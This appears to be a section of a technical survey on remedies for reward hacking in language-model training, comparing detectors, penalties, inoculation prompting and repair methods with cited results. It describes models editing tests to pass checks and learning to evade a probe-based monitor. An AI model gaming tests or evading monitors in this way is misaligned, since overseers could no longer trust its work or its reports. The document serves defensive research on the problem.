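The hacking starts in stage 1, where the filter lets the teacher's hacks into the SFT data. DPO has almost no effect on the hacking, but RLVR turns a rare hack into a common one. Fixing either the data or the tests is enough to prevent this here, but the team should fix both because RLVR might find a hack that the teacher never showed.

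### Closing the loophole

Fixing the check helps both kinds of training, since the same check often filters SFT data and supplies the RL reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each solution in a separate environment, so that the model's changes to its own environment cannot affect the tests. The developers also removed later versions of the code, which could reveal the answer. A language model examined the solutions that passed, and detected hacks got no reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar precautions and the removal of confirmed hacks from all training data. Neither description includes experiments showing how much each measure helped.

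### Penalizing hacks or screening them out

When some loopholes remain, developers can run a reward-hacking detector during RL and either penalize the outputs it flags or leave them out of the update. Leaving them out works like the filter in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where a rejected output has a weight of zero, so the model doesn't learn to repeat it or to avoid it. Penalizing requires a method that can make outputs less likely, such as RL, DPO or KTO.

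*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening on LeetCode problems, with three runs of 200 steps for each setting. Penalties were better at preventing hacking, both with a perfect detector and with simulated ones that were right 90% or 70% of the time. Across all detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But when the detector was poor, penalties also punished honest work, so those models solved 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than models trained with screening at the same detector accuracy. In one run, screening removed more than half of the outputs, so the hacks it missed had more influence on each update.

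A short calculation shows how good a detector has to be. Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of $R$ and that a flag costs $R$. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt passes, $m$ the share of hacks that the detector misses, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. On average a hack earns $Rm$ and an honest attempt earns $R(s-f)$, so hacking still pays better when

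$$s < m + f$$

If a detector is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest attempts, hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. If the detector is right 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 60%. A larger penalty lowers the expected reward for hacking, but it also penalizes honest attempts more heavily when they are wrongly flagged.

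Wong and colleagues followed up with ten runs per setting, each twice as long as before. They used two realistic detectors: a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Neither had been trained on examples of this hack. Most runs still ended in hacking when either detector was used to penalize it. Simulated detectors with the same or lower accuracy worked better because their mistakes were random, so there was no pattern for the model to learn.

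Penalties based on the probe also changed the model's internal activity in ways that made hacks harder for the probe to recognize. Screening with the probe avoided this, though some hacks that the probe had missed from the start still got through. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe. Screening brought no benefit with the judge, but a more capable judge stayed more reliable.

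Adding easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any detector, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Easier problems probably helped because they raise $s$ in the inequality. This need not conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that an easy-to-hard order speeds up hacking, since that order leaves the hard problems, where honest attempts are rarely rewarded, for the end of the run.

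A stricter threshold, easier prompts and a stronger judge together cut hacking on the biographies by 86 percentage points. The best version with a probe cut it by only 9.

Khalifa and colleagues had a more reliable detector, because every hack in *Countdown-Code* involves a file edit that a simple comparison reveals. Penalties of 25%, 50% and 75% of the reward all brought hacking below 20% while the model kept getting better at the game. The largest penalty also cut hacking on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to modify the tests suppressed hacking faster, but the strictest wording reduced honest solutions to zero. Removing the hacks from the SFT data worked best, and it required an exact check only once, before RL.

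### Changing the prompt during training

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to behave in the unwanted way, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that if the model hacks because it was instructed to, training will change its default behaviour less.

Inoculation prompting began with SFT. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more often an instruction made the model misbehave before training, the better it tended to work, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. This couldn't be used to choose a prompt for the base version of Qwen 2, which never hacked in response to any of the instructions, probably because it had not learned to follow them. Anthropic adds that training for more passes over the data sometimes weakened the effect.

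Inoculation may hide a behaviour instead of preventing the model from learning it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated models against the broad misbehaviour that comes from training on insecure code. The models behaved well by default but misbehaved when the prompt was "You are evil" and, to some degree, when it only mentioned writing insecure code. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the related concern that any fixed training prompt, even an irrelevant one, may tie a behaviour to that prompt, which would make inoculation look more effective than it is.

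Inoculation has had mixed results in RL. Khalifa and colleagues found that it almost eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, although the model solved fewer problems early in training. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated models rarely hacked and others hacked almost all the time.

In recontextualization, the model writes its outputs under a prompt that discourages hacking, then trains on them under a prompt that tolerates it. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt allows cheating. The change of prompt reverses the mismatch that made GPT-4o mini hack more after training on honest solutions. Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a version of this method reduced reward hacking in RL.

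*Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that developers should prefer recontextualization to inoculation for reward hacking, since inoculation mainly limits how a behaviour spreads to other situations. With recontextualization, the model also doesn't practise looking for hacks. However, the outputs no longer come from the prompt the model trains on, so they are less on-policy.

### Keeping the default behaviour in place

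A KL penalty holds a model close to its reference on the prompts it trains on, which can also prevent useful learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, apply the penalty under a different prompt. They suggest that a model has a default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, and that changes to it spread to all other contexts. During training with a task-specific system prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$, they therefore penalize changes in how the model responds with no system prompt, written $s_\emptyset$:

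$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual RL loss and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment from *Steering RL Training* and tested every version with the same programmer prompt:

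| Training | Problems solved | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| RL | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| RL with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| RL with the persona-based penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking, but the persona-based one kept most of the improvement in coding. That advantage is less certain than the drop in hacking, because accuracy varied by several points between runs. The RL evidence for the persona-based penalty also comes from only this one model and one loophole. The ordinary KL penalty doesn't always work, since Golechha and colleagues' Olmo model learned to hack despite a fairly strong one.

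The same penalty was less effective under SFT. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of hacks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". With the penalty, hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% under the training prompt. SFT teaches the hack directly, so the penalty only limits where the model uses it. In RL, the model first has to find the hack, and they suggest that the penalty makes this less likely.

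### Repairing a model after training

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and RL methods for repairing a model that had learned to hack during RLHF. They first trained a new reward model to distinguish the model's outputs from those it wrote before RLHF. This reward model roughly recovers what RLHF had rewarded. They then split the new reward into separate features and flagged those that were unusually high on known hacks.

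Three of the four repairs used RL and ignored the flagged features, penalized them, or capped their total contribution. The fourth used rejection sampling to fine-tune the model on the answer to each prompt that scored highest after the flagged features' contribution was subtracted.

| Repair | True reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 23.4% |
| RL, ignoring the flagged features | 4.21 | 10.8% |
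| RL, penalizing them | 4.38 | 8.2% |
| RL, capping them | 4.35 | 8.8% |
| SFT on the best answers | 4.12 | 11.5% |

Beigi and colleagues estimate that the supervised repair achieved about 80% of the gains with half the compute. As with best-of-n distillation, SFT followed the score less closely, but here the score was a better one. All four repairs require roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so they can't fix a hack that nobody has noticed.

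### Remedies for each kind of training

Most of these remedies have both a supervised and an RL version, but the two versions don't always do the same thing. Pessimistic best-of-n is not in the table because it limits selection when a model is in use and doesn't train the model.

| Remedy | Supervised and preference training | RL | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the check | Works wherever the check filters data | Works | Knowledge of the loophole |
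| Remove or screen out hacks | Works, for example with GRIFT on maths | Works with an accurate detector | A check or detector the model has not learned to get past |
| Penalize hacks | Only with losses that use bad examples, such as DPO or KTO | Works with an accurate detector | A detector that stays accurate throughout training |
| Add easier problems | Reduces the share of hacks among the outputs that pass | Delays or reduces hacking | Problems the model can often solve honestly |
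| Inoculation prompting | Often works, but prompts can bring the behaviour back | Mixed results | An instruction that makes the model misbehave |
| Recontextualization | Possible, since it only changes the prompts | Reduced hacking in early work | A prompt that discourages hacking and one that tolerates it |
| Persona-based penalty | Limits hacking to the training prompt | Almost eliminated hacking in one environment | A fixed training prompt and a copy of the original model |
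| IR³ | Most of the benefit at lower cost | Largest improvement in true reward | Examples of the hack |
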